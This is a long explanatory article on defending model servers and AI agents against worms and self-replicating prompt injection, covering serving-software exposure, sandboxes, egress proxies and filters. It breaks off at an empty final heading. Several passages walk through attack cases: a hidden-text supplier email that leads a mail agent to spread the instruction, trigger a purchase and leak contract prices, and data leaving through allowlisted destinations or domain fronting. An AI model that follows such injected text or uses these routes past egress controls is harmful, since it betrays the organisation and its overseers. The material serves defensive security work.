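# Security Architecture for AI Agents and Model Servers Against Self-Spreading Attacks

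## Model servers, agents and the ways attacks spread between them

A large language model is a program that continues text one small unit (a token) at a time. Many organisations run such models on their own servers and use them to build agents, which are programs that let a language model choose actions and carry them out through tools such as mail, files, a shell or a web browser. Securing these systems means deciding which machines may connect to the model, who may use it, what text may reach it and what an agent may do with its output. This is harder when an attack can copy itself between machines or agents, because a security lapse in one system can then affect many others that had none.

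### From a request to an action

Programs use a model through serving software. One common open-source package is vLLM. Its main command starts a local server that loads and serves the language model, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. Other programs reach that server over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and can use any HTTP client, according to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* documentation. The network address where serving software accepts requests and returns a model's output is called a model-serving endpoint. Ollama and Triton, two other packages, also provide such endpoints. A model too large for one machine can run across several, called nodes, which exchange data over connections that outside callers don't need to access.

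A model works only from its trained parameters and the context, which is the text sent with each request. The context window is the space available for that text. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists system instructions (the developer's standing orders), tools, external data and message history among the contents of the context. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, including the headings or tags that developers often use to separate the parts.

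In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. He compares the model with a database, where a programmer can pass a user's input separately from the command and the engine will never interpret that input as a command. A language model has no equivalent because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiting system instructs a model to score CVs and supplies each CV as data. A candidate who hides an instruction in the CV may get the model to follow it. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. The injection is indirect when it arrives in content the system reads, such as the CV, rather than from the person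 using the system.

A model alone can only return text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop that turns the text into actions:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a description of each available tool.
2. The model returns either an answer or a structured request, which names a tool and supplies its arguments (the file to open, say).
3. The application runs the operation.
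4. The application sends a new request with the earlier messages, the model's response and the tool's result.
5. The loop repeats until the model returns something other than a tool request.

Every result therefore becomes context for the next choice, so a web page the agent opened early on can influence a file it writes much later. Ordinary software can refuse an operation after the model requests it and before it runs, but the organisation that runs the agent does not always control this step. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application usually sees the call only after it has finished.

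The software around a model is called the harness. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) explains that the model supplies statistical inference and planning, while the harness supplies prompts, memory, tools, credentials and network reach. The model is therefore the wrong unit for a security analysis. Matsuoka notes that a malicious model on an isolated machine cannot send data out on its own, whereas a clean model in a harness with too many privileges can do substantial harm.

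Memory is the part of the harness that lets an agent carry on from one session to the next. OpenClaw, an agent program that users host themselves, keeps it in plain text files. One of them, as *AgentWorm* (2026) describes the layout, holds the agent's personality and another its operating rules. *ZoneClaw* (2026) writes the context at the start of a session as

$$C_0 = W \parallel u$$

where $W$ is the content of the memory files, $u$ is the user's instruction and $\parallel$ means that the software joins one to the other. The memory comes first, and it comes whether or not it has any bearing on the user's request. The agent can also rewrite these files itself. That is how it adapts to its user, and *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) identifies the same ability as the opening for an attacker: whoever can influence what the agent writes there can influence its later sessions.

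Agents also write to each other. In the arrangement Anthropic describes for long tasks, a lead agent gives a narrow job to a sub-agent, which may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. To the receiving agent, such a message is just more text in its context. Agents can also communicate without messages, when one writes a document that another later finds in a search.

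### An example deployment

Suppose a company has a mail agent that reads incoming mail, searches a shared drive and writes documents to it, and sends messages to other agents, such as one that manages purchasing. The mail agent keeps a notes file, which its harness loads at the start of each session. For every decision, it calls a model on a private server inside the company's network. It may contact only the outside sites listed on an egress allowlist.

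Suppose a supplier emails to say that a delivery will be late. The harness places the email in the context, and the model returns a request to search the drive for the contract. The harness runs the search and adds the contract to the context. The model then requests a short document on the consequences of the delay, a message to the purchasing agent and a new line in the notes file, and the harness carries out all three requests. Although nothing has gone wrong, an outside email has been in the same context as the company's instructions, and text influenced by it has reached a document, another agent and the mail agent's memory.

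The company can use several kinds of control. Network isolation limits which machines can connect to which. In this case, it keeps the model server on a private network and restricts outgoing traffic to the allowlist. Access control sets who or what may call a system, and which actions and data each caller may use. A filter inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks those it classifies as malicious. Security engineers call a control a perimeter defence when it uses network location, identity or known bad patterns to determine what may enter or leave a system.

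### Worms and lateral movement

The US government glossary CNSSI 4009, quoted in IADC's *Worm* entry, defines a worm as a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program that uses networking mechanisms to spread itself." The Morris worm was released from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 2 November 1988 and within 24 hours had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to the FBI's article *The Morris Worm*.

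MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, applies the wider term "lateral movement" to the techniques intruders use to enter and control further systems on a network. A person can do this by hand, with stolen passwords and ordinary administration tools, while a worm does it automatically and repeats it from every machine it reaches. In a deployment like the example company's, automated spread can take three routes: through flaws in the model servers, through text that agents pass on, and through ordinary machines that malware attacks with a model's help.

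### Software flaws in exposed model servers

A worm can attack a model server as it would any other network software. It connects to the server, exploits a programming error to run its own code, and then looks for the next server from that machine. The attack doesn't involve the language model, so it would work the same way if the machine had no model on it.

A server's software and settings determine what anyone who can reach it can do. According to vLLM's *Security* page, traffic between the nodes of a multi-node deployment is insecure by default, because the underlying PyTorch library sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. An operator can require callers to present a key, but the key protects only the addresses under one path prefix. A caller without a key can still use other addresses on the same server to obtain model output or pause generation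 for everyone. If the operator has left development mode on, the caller can also invoke arbitrary internal procedures of the engine, which the page describes as extremely dangerous.

Some of these weaknesses are more useful to a worm than others, because a worm needs a way to run code in order to spread. Taking free model output costs the owner money and pausing a server wastes the owner's time, but neither leaves a copy of the worm behind. Many real flaws don't give an attacker a way to run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes multi-node vLLM deployments in which the primary host opens a communication socket on all of its network interfaces, not just the internal one. The entry classifies the flaw as data exposure, which is serious for the owner but not enough by itself to carry a worm.

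In the example deployment, this route affects the private model server and any other nodes that share its work. The attacker does not need the mail agent to read malicious text, but does need a network path to these machines, perhaps from an infected laptop inside the company, or from the internet if someone has exposed the server by mistake.

### Self-replicating prompts

A self-replicating prompt is an injected instruction that makes an agent copy it to other agents or documents. In the example, it could arrive in a stranger's mail. If the model follows it, the harness writes a copy into a document on the shared drive, as it would any other text. When another agent's search finds the document, the copy enters that agent's context and the cycle can repeat. The attacker needs a model that follows the instruction, a tool that writes somewhere other agents will read, and another agent that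 reads the copy and can also write. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to Morris II, a prompt that spread among mail assistants, and to Prompt Infection, which passed directly from model to model.

Whether such a prompt counts as a worm depends on how strictly the term is defined. It replicates and spreads, but it is not self-contained, because it does nothing without a model to interpret it and a harness to copy it. MITRE's catalogue describes a similar technique, tainting shared content, in which an intruder adds malicious code to a file on a network drive and waits for another user to open it. That technique does harm by running code on the user's machine, whereas a file read by an agent can do harm without containing any code.

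Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that an injection that moves between systems can compromise many of them, while an ordinary injection compromises one system for each success. They also distinguish two ways injected text can outlast a session. Text in a poisoned email or document lies dormant until a search happens to retrieve it, while text in the agent's long-term memory returns in every session. The poisoned document and the memory entry are both persistent carriers, meaning files, memory entries or documents that keep injected text and later bring it back into an agent's context. At the example company, a poisoned document on the drive may sit unread for months, but a poisoned line in the notes file takes effect the next morning.

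This route involves everything the mail agent reads or writes: mail, the shared drive, documents, the notes file and messages to other agents. The model server works as designed, and each copy travels over a connection the company opened on purpose.

### AI-driven worms

The third route is through ordinary machines, and the language model is the attacker's tool rather than the target. An AI-driven worm is self-spreading malware that uses a language model to choose how to attack each machine. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops spreading once administrators have patched the flaws it exploits, whereas an AI-driven worm can examine each machine and devise an attack for it.

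Such a worm needs a capable model, and capable models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which most office machines lack. If the worm called a commercial service, the provider could close the account. A University of Toronto prototype, which The Hacker News reported on in 2026, instead uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download. Infected machines with GPUs run the model for those without.

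In the example deployment, an AI-driven worm attacks the staff's laptops, the file server behind the shared drive and the machine that runs the mail agent. It can also break into the model server and use its GPUs to plan attacks on the other machines. The mail agent's resistance to prompt injection does not affect any of these attacks.

An injected prompt can also start a separate, conventional intrusion if it gets an agent to run the attacker's code, as Brodt and colleagues note. The mail agent has no shell, so a malicious email cannot start such an intrusion through it directly, but the mail agent's messages may still reach an agent that has one. Matsuoka describes a hypothetical company where agents that can only draft text can still carry malicious text to agents that hold shell or cloud credentials and can act on it.

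## How isolation, access control and filtering are applied

Companies protect model servers with largely the same controls they use for databases and web applications. The makers of serving software leave most of this work to whoever installs it. Default settings differ enough between packages that an operator who knows one can easily misconfigure another.

### Controls on the model server

A server's listening address determines where other programs can connect from. Ollama listens by default on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, which only programs on the same machine can reach. An operator who wants to share the model with colleagues changes one environment variable. Ollama then accepts any caller from the network, because it has no authentication, according to Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*. The hosting company centron explains in a tutorial that any such caller can run models,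 download gigabytes of new ones and delete existing ones.

The example company can't keep Ollama's default of accepting connections only from the same machine, because its mail agent and its model run on different machines. It puts the model server on a private subnet, a range of internal addresses that the internet can't reach, and adds a firewall that admits only the machines that use the model.

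Operators of vLLM need to restrict access to several ports. According to vLLM's documentation, PyTorch can open a coordination service on all of the machine's network interfaces, even when the model runs on a single machine. PyTorch's developers intend this behaviour, so operators can't count on a patch. vLLM also has an optional gRPC interface, which stays off until the operator assigns it a port. It has no authentication or encryption, so anyone who reaches it can generate text or pause the engine. vLLM's maintainers advise operators to block every incoming connection except those to the main API port, and to open the internal ports only to trusted machines.

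A firewall doesn't encrypt traffic, so an intruder who gets onto the isolated network can read what the nodes send each other. An operator who needs encryption has to add it separately, for instance with mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, which secures https websites, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. Mutual TLS also requires a certificate from the caller, so a machine without a valid one can't connect.

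vLLM can require callers to provide a key, but the key doesn't protect many of its addresses. The documentation now lists four path prefixes that the key covers, and callers can use one of the addresses outside them to replace the model's trained parameters. The maintainers therefore tell operators not to rely on the key alone and to put vLLM behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives every request first and passes on only those that meet its rules. The proxy should forward requests only to an explicit list of addresses, so that callers can use the inference interface without reaching management functions they don't need. It can also authenticate callers, limit how fast they send requests and keep logs.

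NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* gives similar advice for Triton on using gateways, securing model code and running the server with the fewest privileges it needs. Developers can run Triton on its own, behind a gateway or inside another application, and NVIDIA makes them responsible for securing the deployment. OpenVINO Model Server, another serving package, has no access restrictions or encryption on its endpoints, and OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* also recommends a reverse proxy.

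At the example company, the gateway would accept the mail agent's key only at the address for chat requests. An infected laptop without a key could then not query or pause the model. But malware that took over the machine running the mail agent would have a valid key and could send the model requests up to the rate limit.

### Outgoing traffic, credentials and model files

An infected server needs outgoing connections to reach its next victim, and some features of serving software make such connections at a caller's request. For example, vLLM can fetch an image or audio file from a web address the caller supplies. If the caller supplies an internal address, the server may fetch something the caller could not have reached directly, an attack called server-side request forgery. A common target is the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which programs on a rented cloud machine can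 often obtain that machine's credentials. Operators can give vLLM a list of permitted media sites and configure it to ignore redirects, which could otherwise send it from a permitted site to a forbidden one.

vLLM's demonstration code interpreter has a related weakness. It runs code written by the model inside a Docker container, but it does not isolate the container's network by default. The code may be able to reach the metadata service, the local network and the PyTorch ports described above. An injected prompt that influences the code could therefore attack the server's own software. The interpreter is off unless an operator enables it, and vLLM's maintainers suggest that production users build a stricter one.

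A firewall rule that blocks outgoing traffic from the model server, with a few exceptions, covers both cases. Administrators then have to bring in models and updates through an approved internal store. They also lose features that depend on outside services, such as Ollama's cloud models and web search. Administrators can turn off both of these Ollama features with one setting.

An intruder who can't connect to new machines directly may still find credentials for them. When vLLM spreads a model across machines with the Ray framework, it copies almost every environment variable from the main process to the workers. These variables often hold access tokens for cloud storage or model downloads. vLLM treats the Ray cluster as a single trust zone because anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can already run code on all its machines. Operators can exclude specific variables from the copying or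 keep secrets out of the environment.

Model files need checks because some formats, such as the Python pickle format that many older PyTorch models use, can run code as the file loads. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and descriptive data. An operator can accept only safetensors files and compare each file's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the one the publisher lists. vLLM's cache folders pose the same risk after installation because the server loads their contents without an integrity check, and some of the formats can run code. Anyone who can write to those folders may be able to take over the server, so only the account that runs vLLM should have write access.

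Patching removes known programming errors, such as the exposed socket in OSV's entry, but requires tests and a restart. It does not add authentication to services that developers deliberately built without it, so a fully patched vLLM server on an open network is still open.

A gateway can tell callers apart only until their requests reach the server. vLLM schedules all callers' requests together and lets them share caches. A caller can measure response times to infer whether someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. vLLM's documentation cites research in which eight tokens were enough to detect this with almost perfect accuracy. The maintainers advise operators to run a separate instance for each group of users that must stay isolated.

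### Identities, permissions and approval for agents

On 1 May 2026, agencies from five countries published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency worked with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). In one of the guidance's examples, a phishing email causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the guidance (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents incrementally, limit them to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privileges, with continuous monitoring and human oversight.

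The emphasis on privileges reflects David C's suggestion, in NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, that engineers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in conventional programs, but The Record quotes him as saying that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product or appliance can fully remove. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes him as adding that a system that can't tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model. For other systems, the practical course is to give the model fewer powers.

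The first step is to give each agent a separate identity. If the example company's mail agent logged in with an employee's account, it would have all of that employee's access, and the shared drive would record the employee as the author of everything the agent wrote. If the agent has its own account, the company can limit it to a few folders and can disable the account without locking anyone out. After an attack by a self-replicating prompt, investigators could also search the drive for every document written under that account.

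Credentials can also be narrow and short-lived. A token might expire after an hour and allow its holder to read only one mailbox. Malware that copies the token from the agent's machine can use it only until it expires. Expiry does much less against prompt injection, because the harness obtains a new token whenever the agent needs one, so an agent following an attacker's instructions still has a valid token to use.

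A tool allowlist limits which operations the harness will carry out, whatever the model requests. It can cover a tool's arguments as well as its name, so that the mail agent could write documents in only one folder. For coding agents, which run shell commands, OpenAI provides rules that allow a command, forbid it or make the agent ask first, based on how the command begins.

The agencies want a person to approve each action that has serious consequences, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Somebody still has to decide which actions those are. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, always asks for approval before using a connected tool whose description marks it as destructive, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This works only if the tool's supplier described it correctly. Self-replicating prompts are harder to catch this way because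 they can spread through actions that rarely look high-impact, such as saving a document or sending a short message to a colleague's agent. The person asked to approve such an action would have to read the document or message and recognise the instruction inside.

Files that affect what an agent does later deserve stricter protection. An operator can make the agent's standing instructions, permission settings and list of tools read-only. The mail agent's notes file is harder to protect this way because the agent is supposed to write to it.

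Monitoring helps to limit an attack that gets through. In a later notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour, logs of what agents did and a means to interrupt or halt them. The company would also have to find the copies of a self-replicating prompt. If it stops the mail agent but leaves a poisoned document on the drive, the purchasing agent can still read the document.

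### Sandboxes and egress proxies

An agent that runs code needs a sandbox, a barrier between that code and the rest of the machine. Common types differ mainly in how much of the host's operating system the code can access.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and network connections, but those processes share the host's kernel, the central part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Malicious code in the container may escape by exploiting a flaw in that kernel. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, places a second kernel between the container and the host kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's requests itself, so the host kernel receives far fewer of them. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own full kernel, which the processor's virtualisation hardware keeps apart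 from the host. Code that takes over the microVM's kernel must still break through the virtualisation layer to reach the host.

The stronger barriers have drawbacks. A microVM uses extra memory for its own kernel, and some programs run slowly or not at all under gVisor. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that customers who build agents on the company's platform use isolated compute, such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data.

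Operating systems can also confine a single process without a container. macOS does this with Seatbelt, and the Linux tool bubblewrap runs a command with a restricted view of the file system and network. These methods start quickly and suit a developer's laptop, but, like containers, they leave the host's kernel exposed.

A confined program usually still needs some internet access, which it can get through an egress proxy. The sandbox removes the direct route to the network and leaves only a connection to the proxy, which checks each destination against the egress allowlist. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, where the confined code can't alter it.

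Sandboxing would change little for the example company's mail agent, because its documents and messages leave through approved tools that run in the harness. Sandboxing matters for the other agents that can run code.

### Where filters are placed

A filter can sit at three points in the loop that turns a model's text into actions. An input filter inspects content before it enters the context. In the example, it would scan the supplier's email for text that resembles an instruction to the agent. Because this filter runs before the agent chooses an action, it can assess the email only by its wording.

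An output filter checks the model's text before anyone receives it. It could block a reply that contains customer records, or a document that repeats a long passage from an outside email. Such a passage may be a self-replicating prompt, but the same rule would also block ordinary quotations.

A tool-call filter inspects each structured request after the model issues it and before the harness carries it out. Of the filters, it has the most information available. If the user asked for a note about a late delivery and the agent tries to write to a dozen unrelated folders, the filter can detect the mismatch even when each document looks harmless.

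Some filters match fixed patterns, and others use a second model to classify the text. The second kind handles new wording better but requires an extra model call, and the text it reads may contain instructions aimed at the filter. David C lists detection among several attempts to mitigate prompt injection, including marking data for the model and training it to prioritize real instructions. He objects that they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Detection may still reduce the number of successful attacks, by an amount that depends on the filter's measured accuracy.

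### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, combine most of these controls in different ways. Both run shell commands on a developer's machine, where a mistake can expose source code, passwords and the company's internal network. Anthropic ships Claude Code with its sandbox off, and the user or an administrator turns it on. Codex starts with its sandbox on and network access off, according to OpenAI's documentation.

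When Claude Code's sandbox is on, a command that tries to reach the internet goes through several checks. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network environment whose only outside connection is a relay to a proxy on the same machine. The proxy checks the requested hostname against an allowlist that starts empty. If the host is not on the list, a person usually decides whether to allow it, but in auto mode a classifier model decides. The proxy then looks up the host's IP address and refuses the connection if it leads only to the machine itself or to the cloud metadata service. The command can still reach a host on the company's internal network once that host is on the list.

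The proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it has to trust the hostname the command supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may exploit this with domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted host to the proxy and a different one inside the encrypted request. Allowing a broad domain such as github.com creates a simpler problem, because an attacker can receive stolen data through their own account there.

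Codex is stricter by default, since its commands have no network access. A user who turns network access on gets unrestricted outgoing connections unless they also enable a separate proxy feature. With the proxy on, Codex blocks every destination the user has not listed. It also blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses, even if the user has listed them, until the user makes an explicit exception. This helps limit lateral movement, because an attacker who controls a command on a developer's laptop would probably try the company's internal servers next. OpenAI describes the address check as best effort. An attacker who owns a domain may be able to change its address between the check and the connection, so OpenAI advises users who face that threat to also enforce the limits at a lower layer of the network.

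Claude Code and Codex both let sandboxed commands write to the project folder and to temporary folders. By default, Claude Code also lets these commands read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. It has no built-in list of secrets to block, so users have to name the files they want to protect. Users can also mask a credential, so that the command receives a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved hosts. A malicious command can't use the placeholder elsewhere, but it can still send authenticated requests to those hosts while it runs. In Codex's cloud version, secrets are available during environment setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work.

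Both products keep certain files read-only within the writable folders. Claude Code protects its settings, its skills (stored instructions for particular tasks), its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and the shell's startup files, among others. Codex protects the folders that hold its own configuration and the project's version history. If a command could edit such files, it could grant itself new permissions or plant a program that later runs without a sandbox. The agent has to edit ordinary project documents, so they remain writable, and an instruction copied into one can reach the next agent that opens the project.

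Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and connected tool servers and hooks run with the user's full access. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to rerun it outside. Depending on the mode, a person or a classifier reviews that request, or Claude Code denies it. In the most permissive mode, the command runs without review. An administrator can require the sandbox, prevent Claude Code from starting without it, and disable the retry. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or similar boundary to enclose the file tools and tool servers as well.

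Codex also has a setting that removes both the sandbox and all approval prompts. OpenAI does not permit this setting in its own use of Codex. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox, where it can contact expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

Frequent approval requests can wear users down, and both companies offer a model that can review actions in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier. Codex can send requests to a reviewer agent that checks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. If the review hits an error or times out, the action doesn't run. The Codex reviewer checks only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Edits inside the project folder don't need approval, so the reviewer would never check an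 instruction that the agent copied into a project document.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode for people who handle sensitive data in ChatGPT. It switches off features that could carry data to an attacker. When Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covered its release in February, only certain plans, including ChatGPT Enterprise, had it. OpenAI has since extended it to eligible personal accounts.

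With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Agent mode and deep research, a feature that compiles long reports from the web, stop working, and ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so an injected prompt can't remove them by manipulating the model.

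According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode does not block prompt injection, so malicious text in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer. The mode also doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, so an injected entry there could return in later conversations. It doesn't change Codex's network access either.

In company-managed workspaces, the administrator decides which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises against write actions whose results an attacker might see, and considers them less dangerous when only trusted people can see the results. This makes sense for data theft, where the attacker has to receive something. But a self-replicating prompt can spread without sending anything back to the attacker, even through a document that only colleagues can open, if their agents read it.

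### The controls at the example company

The company from the earlier example could apply these controls as follows. "Server flaws" means worms that exploit serving software, "prompts" means self-replicating prompts, and "malware" means AI-driven worms.

| Control | What it inspects | Spread it could break | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private subnet and firewall for the model server | Network address and port | Server flaws and malware, from machines that the firewall excludes | Staff need a private connection to use the model from outside |
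| Authenticating gateway | Caller's identity and the address requested | Server flaws that need a blocked address; malware without a valid key | Somebody must issue and replace keys |
| No outgoing traffic from the model server | Destination | Server flaws and malware, after they infect the server | Administrators import models and updates by hand |
| Patching and checks on model files | Software version, file format and hash | Server flaws that are already known; malware that relies on them | Restarts, and delays before new models are available |
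| Separate identity and narrow credentials for the mail agent | Account and requested action | Prompts and malware, outside the permitted folders and mailboxes | Some tasks fail until an administrator grants access |
| Tool allowlist | Tool name and arguments | Prompts, if it removes the tool that makes copies | The agent loses that function |
| Human approval before the agent writes or sends | The proposed action | Prompts, if the reader recognises the copied instruction | Frequent interruptions |
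| Read-only notes file | File path | Prompts that return through memory | The agent no longer learns from its work |
| Egress allowlist for the mail agent | Outside destination | Malware that needs an outside server; prompts only where they spread through outside sites | New sites need approval |
| Sandbox for agents that run code | Files and connections that the code requests | Malware that starts from an injected prompt | Some programs don't work inside it |
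| Filters at input, output and tool call | Text and proposed actions | Prompts that the filter recognises | Delays, and blocked messages that were harmless |

The first four controls all protect the model server, and the company can apply them without changing what the mail agent does. The controls that act on self-replicating prompts mostly restrict the agent or add work for its users. As a compromise for the notes file, the harness could hold each proposed line until an employee accepts it. An employee would then read both the line about the late delivery and anything the supplier's email had added.

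## Why attacks written as text pass perimeter defences

An injected instruction can pass every check that perimeter controls make on source, destination, identity and known bad patterns, even when those controls work as designed. The instruction arrives by a route that the company opened on purpose, and the agent that reads it has a valid account and acts with its own access rights.

The attack works only if the model follows the instruction. Models don't always do so, and measured success rates vary widely between tests, but network rules and account permissions don't affect whether they do.

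### One malicious email at the example company

Suppose an attacker takes over a supplier's mail account and writes to the example company about a late delivery. The email also contains instructions in the same colour as the background, which a person wouldn't notice. If the agent follows them, it will copy the instructions into everything it writes, have the purchasing agent place an order, and send the company's contract prices to an outside site.

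The company's mail server checks the sender's domain and scans for known malware. The account is genuine and the email contains only text, so the server delivers it. The mail agent opens the mailbox with its own short-lived credential, which the company issued for this purpose.

If the company has an input filter, the filter scans the email's wording next and may stop the attack. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. An attacker can also encode the text, hide it in an image, or send a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

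The harness then sends the email to the model server. The firewall checks which machine is calling, and the gateway checks the key and the address requested. Both checks pass, as they would for any other email. The model returns requests to search the drive, write a document and send a message. The tool allowlist permits all three because the company deployed the agent to do them. The drive confirms that the mail agent's account may write to the chosen folder. A sandbox would not stop the attack, because the attack runs no code.

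The purchasing agent's harness can correctly verify that the message came from the mail agent. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out that agents may accept instructions from one another without checking whether the sender has the authority to give them. The mail agent can't place orders itself, but if the purchasing agent acts on the message, the ordering system receives the request from an account that is allowed to place them.

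Human approval or a tool-call filter could still interrupt the attack, because both look at the proposed action itself.

### How data leaves through a permitted destination

The attacker still has to get the contract prices out of the company's network. If the egress allowlist includes a web portal where the company exchanges forms with its suppliers, and the attacker controls a supplier's account, the agent can send the prices by filling in a form. The egress proxy checks the destination and allows the connection because the portal is on its list.

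An attacker can also take over a permitted destination. ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce included in Brodt and colleagues' survey of incidents, showed that an attacker could spend five dollars on an expired domain that was still on an allowlist and use it to extract customer data.

Companies that use an outside provider's model must allow traffic to that provider. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a hijacked agent with valid credentials sending data out through this encrypted traffic, which is hard to interpret with standard tools for detecting data loss and intrusions. The attacker would still need a way to collect the data, perhaps through an account with the same provider.

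*Silent Egress* (2026) compares such leaks with server-side request forgery. Ordinarily, the attacker in a request forgery controls details of the request the server sends. Here the attacker only writes text that influences the agent, and the model composes the request. The attacker doesn't need to know which tools the agent has or what format they use.

Brodt and colleagues cite the software developer Simon Willison's three conditions for data theft from an agent: it reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside. Many useful agents meet all three, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, from which the EchoLeak attack extracted data by email. An empty allowlist would keep the example company's mail agent from communicating with the outside, so the prices would stay inside, but the copy of the instruction on the shared drive would remain.

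### The confused deputy

Security engineers saw this kind of failure long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, lost its billing records. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write there.

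Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in that directory, and no way to keep them apart. A check on file names would not have worked, since some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

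The mail agent also holds rights that an outsider lacks and reads text that the outsider wrote. But Hardy's remedy relies on the programmer knowing whether each write is for statistics or for the user, and stating this in the code. When a model generates a request to write a document, the harness can't reliably determine which part of the context led to it.

Researchers use the term in more than one sense. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy by two conditions:

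$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

Here $R$ is the set of permitted accesses. The user has no right to the target resource, but the agent does. In the paper's example, an employee who cannot access the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries from an agent that can. The company can prevent this by limiting the agent to the rights of the person it serves.

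That limit would not stop the malicious email, because the employee who uses the mail agent may be allowed to read contracts, write to the drive and contact purchasing. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes this case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that systems check both the chain of delegation and provenance at every tool call. The chain of delegation shows who gave the agent its authority, and provenance shows where the content behind the request came from. In the example, the delegation is sound at every step, and only provenance, which ordinary access control does not record, would reveal that a supplier's email led to the order.

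### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, whereas early research on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker would be the person typing into the model. They named this attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and test applications built on GPT-4. Text on a web page could influence the assistant in the browser's sidebar even when the user couldn't see the text.

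Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text in this way to running arbitrary code. They also predicted worms, because a mail program that reads and sends messages could carry an instruction from one user to the next. More than three years later, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that models still don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

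Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command into an input such as a web form and badly written software runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. Remedies for related flaws also depend on the underlying system distinguishing commands from data. Some ARM processors, for example, can tag memory by purpose and enforce the separation.

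David C worries that engineers who expect a fix for prompt injection as complete as the one for SQL injection will repeat an earlier mistake. Developers built SQL databases into many websites before most of them had dealt with SQL injection, and attacks peaked around 2010. After a decade of breaches, better defaults made the flaw rare. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection from the start.

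Another reason Brodt and colleagues object to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is that SQL injection usually affects a database, while an attacker who injects a prompt can use any permission or tool that the application has. They find script injection a closer match, because it too takes effect inside an application and can lead to the attacker's code running on the machine.

### The promptware kill chain

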